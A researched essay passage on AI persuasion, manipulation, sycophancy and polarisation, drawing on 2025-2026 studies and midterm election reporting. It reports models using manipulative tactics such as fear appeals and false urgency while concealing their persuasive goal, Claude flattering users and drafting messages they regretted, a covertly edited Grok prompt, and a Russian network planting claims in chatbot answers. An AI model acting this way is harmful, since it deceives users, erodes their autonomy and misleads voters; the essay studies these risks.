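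### Choosing which true facts to mention

Suppose the assistant drops the frightening language and tells the tenant only that the measure would save him $900. The statement is true and relevant, so it looks like rational persuasion. But the assistant leaves out the possible effect on new building, so the tenant may decide differently than if he knew both facts. Jones and Bergen had this case in mind when they wrote that there may be "no bright line" between rational and manipulative persuasion.

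Every answer leaves something out, so a rule against selecting facts would forbid all answers. A 200-word reply about rent limits, for example, must omit nearly everything economists have written on the subject. The accounts above suggest better questions, such as whether the assistant left out the drawback because it mattered little or because mentioning it might have lost the campaign a vote.

What the tenant thinks he is reading also matters. A campaign leaflet would also mention only the $900, but he would know it came from one side and could look for the other side's. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that exaggerating one option's advantages probably works best on someone who believes he is getting objective advice. The same selection of facts could therefore be fair from a chatbot that says it works for the campaign, and manipulative from an assistant that has handled his finances for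 a year. Personal information makes this worse, because an assistant with information about his worries can predict which omission he is least likely to notice.

### Measuring manipulation

Jones and Bergen thought experiments might have to settle whether anyone can draw the distinction reliably. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They measured process and outcome separately.

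Participants first gave their opinion on a public policy, or on which of two fictitious investment funds or two fictitious health supplements to choose. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which argued for one side without revealing that this was its goal. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they did not mention such tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

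To measure the process, a language model checked every AI reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against another group
- casting doubt on the person's sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own judgement or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a persuasive goal. In simulated conversations, where another model played the participant, these rates were higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%, but the rate was 1.9% when Gemini was instructed only to help the simulated person decide. Giving a model a side to argue for may therefore be enough to produce some manipulation, even if nobody asks for it.

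The researchers counted how many people changed sides. The table is calculated from their published counts and covers people who began on the side opposite the one the cards or the model favoured.

| Subject | Changed sides after reading cards | After talking to an AI with only a goal | After talking to an AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
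| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of manipulative replies but won over hardly any more people. Results with and without these instructions differed by more than chance would explain only for the supplements. Among people who already leaned towards the fund that Gemini favoured, the preference also became much stronger more often with the instructions (49% of cases) than without them (42%).

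These results are mildly reassuring because they give a persuader little reason to manipulate people about politics. They also mean that a company can't judge how manipulative its chatbot is by how many minds it changes. People were less likely to change their views in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that turned them against a group or cast doubt on their sources. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show which tactics work.

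The process measure is less reliable than the percentages suggest. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set chosen for difficulty. On such cases, experts and ordinary raters also agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, scoring −0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results give some experimental support to Jones and Bergen's doubt about a bright line.

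None of the eight tactics covers leaving out relevant facts, so an assistant that told the tenant only about the $900 would not count as manipulative. Even the cards in this study were deliberately one-sided. Akbulut and colleagues also left highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work, so an assistant that knows about its user's debts remains untested. Results from one country may not hold in another, since participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

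### When people hand over their judgement

An assistant can weaken its user's autonomy even if no campaign pays for it and nobody has set it a goal. The tenant might ask it how to vote and do what it tells him. He might do the same the next week about his job, and then about his girlfriend.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. The team calls a person disempowered if his beliefs about his situation are false, his value judgements are not really his own, or his actions do not fit his values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for each of these. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read and rate the conversations. When they compared a sample with human ratings, more than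 95% of the models' ratings were within one step on a four-step scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these cases daily. Severe cases in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude were even rarer.

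Milder cases were much more common on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure for software development was below 1%. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude declared a partner "toxic", or wrote every message a user sent during a courtship, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before replying.

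Users usually asked for Claude's verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom argued with the reply. Where their beliefs were at risk, Claude more often endorsed what they already thought than made something up. This resembles the sycophancy that Barnes predicted more than propaganda.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in a small number of conversations. In 0.048%, users had adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of them went on believing it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. Each rating covered a single conversation, so the study could not detect a habit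 of deferring to Claude that grew over months.

Users' ratings are a poor safeguard. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in who was giving feedback. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings could encourage deference without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings might reflect a real and lasting wish to defer.

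Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in 37,657 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged and speak frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). After Anthropic changed the training data, the rate in relationship advice was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6, and rates fell in other areas too. Companies can therefore reduce sycophancy, though Anthropic acknowledges that it is still unclear what good guidance from an AI is.

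Both studies describe what chatbots and users wrote, so they can't show how much sycophancy changes people's lives. Someone whom Claude encouraged to leave her partner might have left anyway. Experiments show more directly that people act on AI advice. In Rahman and colleagues' investment trial, for example, many people changed their ranking of the companies after talking to the AI. But that AI had instructions to argue for a particular ranking, whereas a sycophantic adviser mostly encourages what people were already inclined to do. Testing the effect of sycophancy would mean randomly assigning people a frank or a flattering adviser and following their decisions for months.

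### Relying on an adviser by choice

People rely on others' judgement all the time without losing control of their lives. Patients follow doctors, and voters with little time follow a newspaper or a trade union. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and note that children rightly defer to their parents. They also say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation is not disempowered by losing that skill. A tenant who lets his assistant read a 60-page ballot measure may understand his choice better than a neighbour who tries to read it alone and gives up after a few pages.

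This reply works best for facts and calculations. When the tenant asks how much the measure would save him, he knows what he wants to find out and needs help doing so. But whether his $900 matters more than homes for people who haven't moved to the city yet depends on his values. Sharma and colleagues think an AI should help users work out their own answers to such questions, because even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its values for theirs.

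A person may be able to delegate a judgement about values without losing her autonomy. Few people would say that a union member loses hers by voting as her union recommends. She knows what the union stands for, chose it for that reason, and can vote against its leaders or leave. But someone who follows an AI assistant's recommendation usually has a much vaguer idea of the values behind it, and the company can change those values overnight with new instructions.

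A user can therefore rely on an assistant and still be autonomous, but only under certain conditions. He has to know whose interests it serves, which the tenant in the unfair version did not. He needs some evidence that it is reliable on the subject in question, and a year of correct repayment plans is little evidence that it is reliable on housing policy. It should give its reasons and the main objections when he asks, so that he can disagree. He must also be able to stop relying on it, which is harder if he has lost the habit of asking anyone else. In the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, some groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice.

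Choosing to defer to an AI doesn't show that it respected a person's autonomy, because the people who regretted sending Claude's messages had also chosen to send them. A better sign is whether someone still endorses the arrangement after seeing how it turned out, but by then they may have already voted or the relationship may have ended. Medicine faces the same difficulty, since doctors control both the treatment and much of what patients understand about their health. Rather than relying on patients alone, medical institutions train doctors in ethics and expect them to respect patients' choices. An assistant that knows about a person's debts, health and marriage has similar power over them, and they can't inspect its training or instructions.

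## Whether personalised answers divide the public or bring it together

Suppose a baker opposes her town's charge for drivers and a cyclist across the street supports it. If they both read the local newspaper, they can at least argue from the same facts. If each asks an AI assistant instead, the assistants might adapt to their users until the two neighbours no longer agree on how many shops have closed. But companies train their models on much the same text, so the neighbours might also get nearly the same answer, which could bring their views closer together.

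Some people argue that personalised AI answers will increase polarisation, the distance between political camps, while others argue that they will reduce it. Researchers measure polarisation by how far apart people's opinions are and by how much people dislike the other side, which they call affective polarisation.

### Conversations that nobody else can see

The prediction that personalised answers will divide the public starts from sycophancy. Barnes expected assistants to give their users strong arguments for what they already believed. Memory makes this easier, because an assistant that has stored someone's opinions can favour them even when the question doesn't reveal them. If users reward agreement, assistants could come to give people with different views increasingly different answers, without anyone planning it.

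Privacy could make the damage hard to repair. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* points out that propaganda on social media is public, so journalists can find it and opponents can reply. A companion chatbot talks to one person at a time, so no outsider can answer what it says. The essay describes a hypothetical Russian companion that offers mental health support while presenting the war in Ukraine as a defence against NATO. A user it had helped through a divorce would be slow to believe that it was spreading propaganda. The essay warns about what states could do and does not document a campaign of this kind.

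The problem can arise without a hostile state. If the newspaper exaggerates the number of closed shops, the cyclist can write to the editor, and the baker may see his letter. If the baker's assistant makes the same mistake, the cyclist doesn't find out that she has read it, so he can't correct it.

Canvassers and relatives also persuade people in private, but a campaign with 500 canvassers has trouble keeping its script secret because any of them could show it to a reporter. A chatbot's instructions can apply to millions of conversations while only a few employees know what they are.

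### Why chatbots might pull people together

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make people's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge by letting readers compare texts and letting Protestants reach a mass audience. American television news made them converge from the 1950s to the 1990s, when three networks with similar programmes supplied most of it. Matthews groups social media with the printing press and language models with television news.

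Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. After an immigration agent killed a driver in Minneapolis, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives in the discussion. Matthews thinks rival models would have given similar replies, because they all learned from similar text. Unlike a social media feed, a chatbot with no information about its user behaves much the same for everyone.

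The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) supports part of this. It compared 15 models with leading economists' answers to 885 propositions. The models mostly took the same side as the experts when the experts agreed, but did worse when the experts were split. Public convergence on expert opinion is therefore most plausible for questions that experts have largely settled, which many political questions are not.

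The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch reports in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that every major chatbot he tested nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. This held even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines, which are more common among people who post on social media than among the general public.

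However, James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate the users, and calculated each user's new opinion by giving 80% weight to the old one and 20% to the chatbot's answer. Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% with the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the models had instructions to persuade.

Much depends on that formula. Suppose the baker's support for the charge is 10 out of 100 and the cyclist's is 90.

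| What the chatbot does | Position of its answers (baker, cyclist) | New opinions (baker, cyclist) | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both the same answer | 55, 55 | 19, 83 | 64 |
| Leans towards each user | 30, 75 | 14, 87 | 73 |

The gap shrinks from 80 points in both cases, even though in the second case the chatbot told each neighbour roughly what they wanted to hear. In the formula, any answer milder than the user's own view moderates that view. A real person might take a mild version of her own opinion as confirmation and become surer of it.

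Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That is not quite fair, since Burn-Murdoch compared chatbots that knew a user's politics with chatbots that didn't. His results are useful evidence that chatbots' answers are more moderate than many users' views, but they don't show that users become more moderate.

### The same question with memory on and off

Matthews partly acknowledges a weak point in his argument. He thought few people would give a chatbot enough context to change its answers much, because he was thinking of power users who write their own instructions. But memory now supplies context automatically. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton set out to measure how much this makes answers differ between users.

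Most audits of political answers send questions to a model through a developer interface, which leaves out the memory and other features that customers use. The Princeton researchers instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, each participant installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own account. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One request for voting advice was "I care most about my cost of living. Who should I vote for?" followed by the name of the race.

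ChatGPT answered each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges scored the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). The participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT.

With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 SD. The researchers equate 0.12 SD with about a tenth of a point, so this is about 0.08 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart. The average would move that much if one answer in twelve shifted by a full point and the rest stayed the same. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers each moved that far in opposite directions, the gap between them would grow by less than 0.2 points.

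Individual answers could change much more, as the two examples that the researchers published show.

| | Change with memory on (points) |
|---|---|
| Average shift towards the user's own party | About 0.08 |
| Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices | 1.5 |
| Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy | 3 |

The Michigan user's answer went from neutral to the Democratic end of the scale, and it recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both answers were given with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory was the reason.

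The slant usually came from what an answer emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. This leaves open whether ChatGPT was flattering people. A Democrat who has often asked about health insurance may get an answer that dwells on health policy, where she prefers her party's record. The answer would score as more Democratic even if ChatGPT had tailored it only to the topics she cares about.

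The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The shift towards users' own parties was statistically significant only at the usual threshold (p < 0.05), while the evidence that memory changed the slant at all was much stronger. The true effect of personalisation could be larger than measured, because a model can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The 160 participants were all willing to give researchers access to their accounts, and they could hide parts of the answers before the researchers saw them.

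The results so far show answers shifting in the direction that the forecast of division predicts, but only very slightly. This is also compatible with the forecast of convergence, because a Republican's answer can move slightly towards her party and still be far more moderate than the posts she would otherwise have read. To compare the two effects, researchers would have to measure how far each answer was from the user's own opinion, as well as how far it moved when memory was on.

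### Trials of chatbots that try to reduce polarisation

Moderate answers bring people together only if people respond to them. Walter (2025) tested this in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. In December 2024 he asked 811 Americans how much their country should help Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to win). He excluded anyone who chose 4 (keep support at its current level), and the rest talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes.

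In the treated group, GPT-4o had instructions to move people towards the midpoint, 4, using arguments Walter had checked. They ended up 0.39 points closer to it than the control group. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. The effect was still significant about a month later among the 70% who answered a survey disguised as an unrelated study. But the large majority of people did not change their answer at all. Treated participants said they understood their opponents better, but did not like them any better.

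The control group's chatbot resembled the flattering assistant that pessimists fear. Walter told it to make people feel validated and leave more confident in their opinion. Six minutes of this did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives, but people enjoyed and trusted the validating chatbot more than the other one, and felt that it dealt better with their concerns. A company that chose between the two by customer ratings would therefore pick the validating one, even though it left participants as divided as before.

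Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, compared the same arguments about immigration when presented by GPT-4o, by human persuaders who could earn a bonus, and in a text. There was no significant difference between the three, though the text produced the largest average move towards the midpoint. Conversation had a clear advantage over text in the British experiments, where the models could bring in facts without a limit on the number. Walter's chatbot worked from the same list of arguments that the readers saw, which may be why it did no better than the text.

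The midpoint of a scale may also be the wrong answer. Walter chose it because people who want less polarisation rarely agree on where everyone should end up. If new evidence showed that one side was right about Ukraine, a chatbot that moved everyone to the middle would make half of them less accurate.

Another trial changed people's feelings and perceptions but not their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The table compares two of these versions with a third, in which the chatbot supported the participant's own party and agreed with them, as in the political conversations people have most often.

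| Chatbot's role | Gap in warmth between the parties | Perceived gap between the parties' positions |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | 11% smaller | 19% smaller |
| Own party, disagrees | 7% smaller | 9% smaller |

People warmed to the other party when a chatbot from that party agreed with them. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, they mostly cooled towards their own party, which narrows the gap in how they feel about the two parties without making them friendlier to opponents. People also found these surprising conversations less satisfying. The only effect left at least four weeks later was that people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw that party as further from their own view.

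An ordinary assistant does not claim to be a Republican or a Democrat, so we can't infer much from these results about how ChatGPT affects its users. Kim and colleagues regard the chatbot mainly as a research tool for separating party from opinion, which is hard to do with human partners because someone from the other party usually disagrees.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether arguing with an AI could reduce division. They had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view in two sessions, two weeks apart, either with a chatbot that took the opposite side or alone in an essay. People who defended their own view against the chatbot came to view the two sides more similarly, by 0.27 SD after a friendly discussion and 0.34 SD after a debate.

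Across all versions, though, the chatbot was no better than the essay at reducing hostility. Among those who defended their own view, talking to the chatbot lowered support for democratic norms compared with writing an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so both comparisons are rough. Zhu and colleagues caution against treating AI conversation as a "silver bullet".

The trials together suggest that a chatbot designed to disagree with people or surprise them can bring them somewhat closer. In two of the trials, people liked those conversations less than the comfortable alternative.

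### Wrong answers about how and where to vote

Shared answers help the public only if they are right, and in autumn 2026 chatbots often gave wrong answers to basic questions about the election. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots that used addresses in every American county. The chatbots did not name the voter's congressional district in 48% of more than 3,000 guides, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. About one guide in nine therefore pointed a voter to the wrong race for the House of Representatives.

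ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri, and Claude said a candidate for Wyoming state treasurer was running for the Senate. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ made the most mistakes about districts. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest, but only because they usually named no district. Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides after the newspaper contacted the company.

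A separate study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report, 13.9% of the answers in October were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong, as were about a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

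These errors are evidence against the simplest version of both forecasts. They had little to do with flattery, since nobody wants to be told the wrong registration deadline. But chatbots with similar training also failed to agree on facts that any election office could confirm. Matthews's argument is strongest on topics where a model has been trained on a lot of reliable text, and much less reliable text exists about one county's ballot.

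Schaul and Duncan did trace several of the mistakes to a common origin, voter-guide websites that seemed to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong district because it relied on one of these sites, whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". A chatbot can repeat one person's error to thousands of voters as an authoritative answer. The owner corrected his site when he heard about the error, but nobody could send a correction to the people who had already asked.

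### When one slant reaches everyone

If assistants do bring people together, they might bring them to the wrong view. Suppose 10,000 people vote in the town's referendum, with 5,050 against the charge and 4,950 for it. If each person's assistant leans towards what they already think, both sides become more certain but the charge still fails. If everyone uses the same assistant and it leans slightly in favour, persuading just one opponent in 50 moves 101 votes, and the charge passes by 5,051 to 4,949.

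Even a slant this small can matter if it is shared, because no opposite slant offsets it. It can also influence people outside political conversations. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on experiments in which suggestions from an AI writing tool shifted people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. People also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

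At present the public would get at least two political slants, depending on the model. The research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

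The test exaggerates the difference, because a model with only a faint preference could still name the same party every time it has to choose. OpenAI also objected that the developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit, in which ChatGPT hardly ever recommended anyone, supports this. But the direction of the difference matches Burn-Murdoch's results. If conservatives come to prefer Grok and liberals ChatGPT, the public could divide by brand, as it did with cable news, even if neither product adapted its answers to individual users.

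Matthews takes the risk of uniformity seriously and illustrates it with television news, which he otherwise uses as a hopeful example. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of the three network newscasts. Viewers shared a picture of events that came largely from officials and established institutions. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble. If the public had converged on the networks' view in 1961, people would have agreed with one another but been wrong.

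If people converged on expert opinion, as Williams forecasts, there would be a similar risk, because experts also make mistakes and somebody has to notice them. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) reviews studies in fields from academic prose to visual art and finds that wide use of language models makes people's work more alike. If models also made people's objections more alike, a society would have fewer chances to notice its experts' mistakes.

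One practical advantage of uniform answers is that outsiders can check them. When a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, a reporter who types in the question sees what the baker saw, and the cyclist can publish a reply. To see personalised answers, the Princeton researchers needed 160 people to open their accounts, and even then they saw only replies to questions they had written themselves. Their data would not have shown what a chatbot brings up unprompted during a conversation about something else.

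## Who directs the persuasion, and what limits them

A user sees a chatbot's replies but usually not the instructions behind them. The company that trained the model writes some of these instructions, and a business that builds a product on the model can add its own. Whoever controls the instructions can use the same model to inform people or to steer them, so forecasts of both benefit and harm depend on who has that control and what limits it.

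### Developers

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues give baseball and sinus treatments as examples of what users had been discussing. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

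One edit to a short text had changed what Grok told people all over the world. But users noticed quickly, and there is no evidence that the remarks changed anyone's mind. A subtler attempt would be harder to spot. In their eight-week field experiment, Velez and colleagues had a second model check the chatbot's remarks about basic income and delete closing paragraphs that sounded forced. The remarks had little effect but still made users slightly less willing to keep using the service. The researchers conclude that a company could achieve much only by persuading people openly, which regulators could restrict more easily and customers would be more likely to resent.

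That conclusion is less reassuring for subjects that users raise themselves. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, around ten times the share in late September. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the subject was a judicial race or ballot measure. A developer that wanted to sway one of those contests could try to do so in conversations that users had already started about it.

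Amodei has warned that AI companies could brainwash their users, but a company might gain more from nudging them on a few policies that affect its business. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their subject partly for this reason. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Regulation of AI would be an even more obvious subject.

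### Advertising and personal agents

Advertising gives companies a more constant reason to influence people than politics does. OpenAI introduced advertisements in some of its consumer products in early 2026 (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see, although it says it excludes subjects such as politics, religion and health.

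Users can recognise an advertisement beside an answer much more easily than they would recognise an answer that a company had shaped to sell something. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising ChatGPT's responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, because a small commercial slant would look much like an ordinary recommendation.

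Personal agents make the problem harder because they act as well as advise. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things unprompted, through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. If the baker asks such an agent to renew the insurance on her vans, and it picks the insurer that pays the agent's maker a commission, it has steered her spending without having to persuade her.

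### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns had chatbots text voters before the midterms. Campaigns load the chatbots with approved material and tell them how to engage people. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used it.

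A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That is 5 to 20 long conversations for every 1,000 voters texted. His firm's totals suggest a similar rate, with 2.5 million texts leading to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

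In the field experiment, one overt conversation about basic income moved support by 21 percentage points. If each long text conversation did as well, a campaign would win over roughly one to four people for every 1,000 it texted. The real number is probably lower, because voters who argue with a candidate's chatbot are likely to have firmer views about the candidate than most people have about basic income. But texts are cheap, and the firm's 30,000 conversations would have kept a large team of canvassers busy for months.

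The information chatbots collect may be more useful to campaigns than the votes the chatbots win directly. According to NPR, campaigns use people's answers to shape later messages. A canvasser's notes serve the same purpose, but a chatbot keeps a full record of every exchange.

Some people in the texting business object. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks it is unethical to let generative AI talk to voters, and says campaigns should at least disclose immediately when a persuasive bot is replying. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive campaigns, fears that people will get a chatbot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Vendors told NPR that their clients preferred not to talk about using the technology, partly because they didn't know how the public would react.

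Campaigns can also try to influence chatbots they don't run. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests, two Claude models did so for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Anyone whose website turns up in the search can therefore affect the answer. The Washington Post found an accidental case, in which ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong district because of one man's voter-guide site. A campaign could do the same on purpose by publishing pages about its opponent for chatbots to find. Its claims would then reach voters through an assistant they regard as neutral.

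### Governments and covert operators

The best-documented attempt to plant material in chatbots' answers comes from Pravda, a Russian network of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. But Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found such claims in only about 5% of answers. They think chatbots mostly cite the network when reliable outlets have written little on the question. If they are right, the danger is greatest for obscure claims, which people ask about least.

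Governments and their supporters also misuse commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some were influence operations, and some involved surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Suspected state-sponsored groups and state propaganda institutions were behind some of the operations. Amodei feared that governments would combine surveillance with AI propaganda, and the report is evidence that people are trying to use AI for both. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

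There is much less evidence for what pessimists fear most, a government using a trusted chatbot to change people's views over months. In *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, Matt Freear points out that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek censors itself in real time and stores its users' data beyond democratic oversight. This censorship already influences users by limiting what they read. Freear also worries that a hostile state could mine the conversations for insights into another country's population, but this is a possibility rather than a known operation.

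He also notes that some supporters of an Islamic State affiliate objected on ideological grounds when a media channel sympathetic to the affiliate adopted AI newsreaders.

### What company rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced the latest version, which is based on five values. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

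According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI has not changed its most basic commitments, which it calls red lines. In the *Model Spec* (2025), these include a promise not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make the model less objective. OpenAI would break that promise if it deliberately repeated the Grok episode with ChatGPT.

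The protection is weaker in products that other businesses build on OpenAI's models. The Model Spec gives OpenAI's fixed rules the most authority, followed by the business's instructions and then the user's. Objectivity is only a default, so a business can switch it off with an explicit instruction that the user may never see. The red line against manipulation still applies, but a model that gives people true but one-sided facts may not count as manipulating them, and neither philosophers nor human raters agree on where manipulation begins.

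Companies also have separate rules on what customers may do. The table is based on Bernard's June 2026 comparison and on Anthropic's own account of its policy.

| Company | Position on political uses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars large-scale campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and took no political advertisements for the midterms |
| Anthropic | Bars deceptive campaigns and fake content, but treats writing ordinary campaign material as legitimate |
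| Perplexity | Bars use for political campaigns |
| Google | Bars deceptive advertisements, but its election statement has no specific rules on deceptive content made with Gemini |
| Meta | Gives no safeguards for Meta AI in its election statement |
| xAI | Has no clear election policy |

A firm that used OpenAI's models to run thousands of text conversations for a candidate would break OpenAI's rules, but it could look for a company with looser ones.

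Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on whether such rules work. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election requests, half of them harmful. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried step by step to get help with an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about one in 50,000 American conversations with Claude in one week broke the company's election rules.

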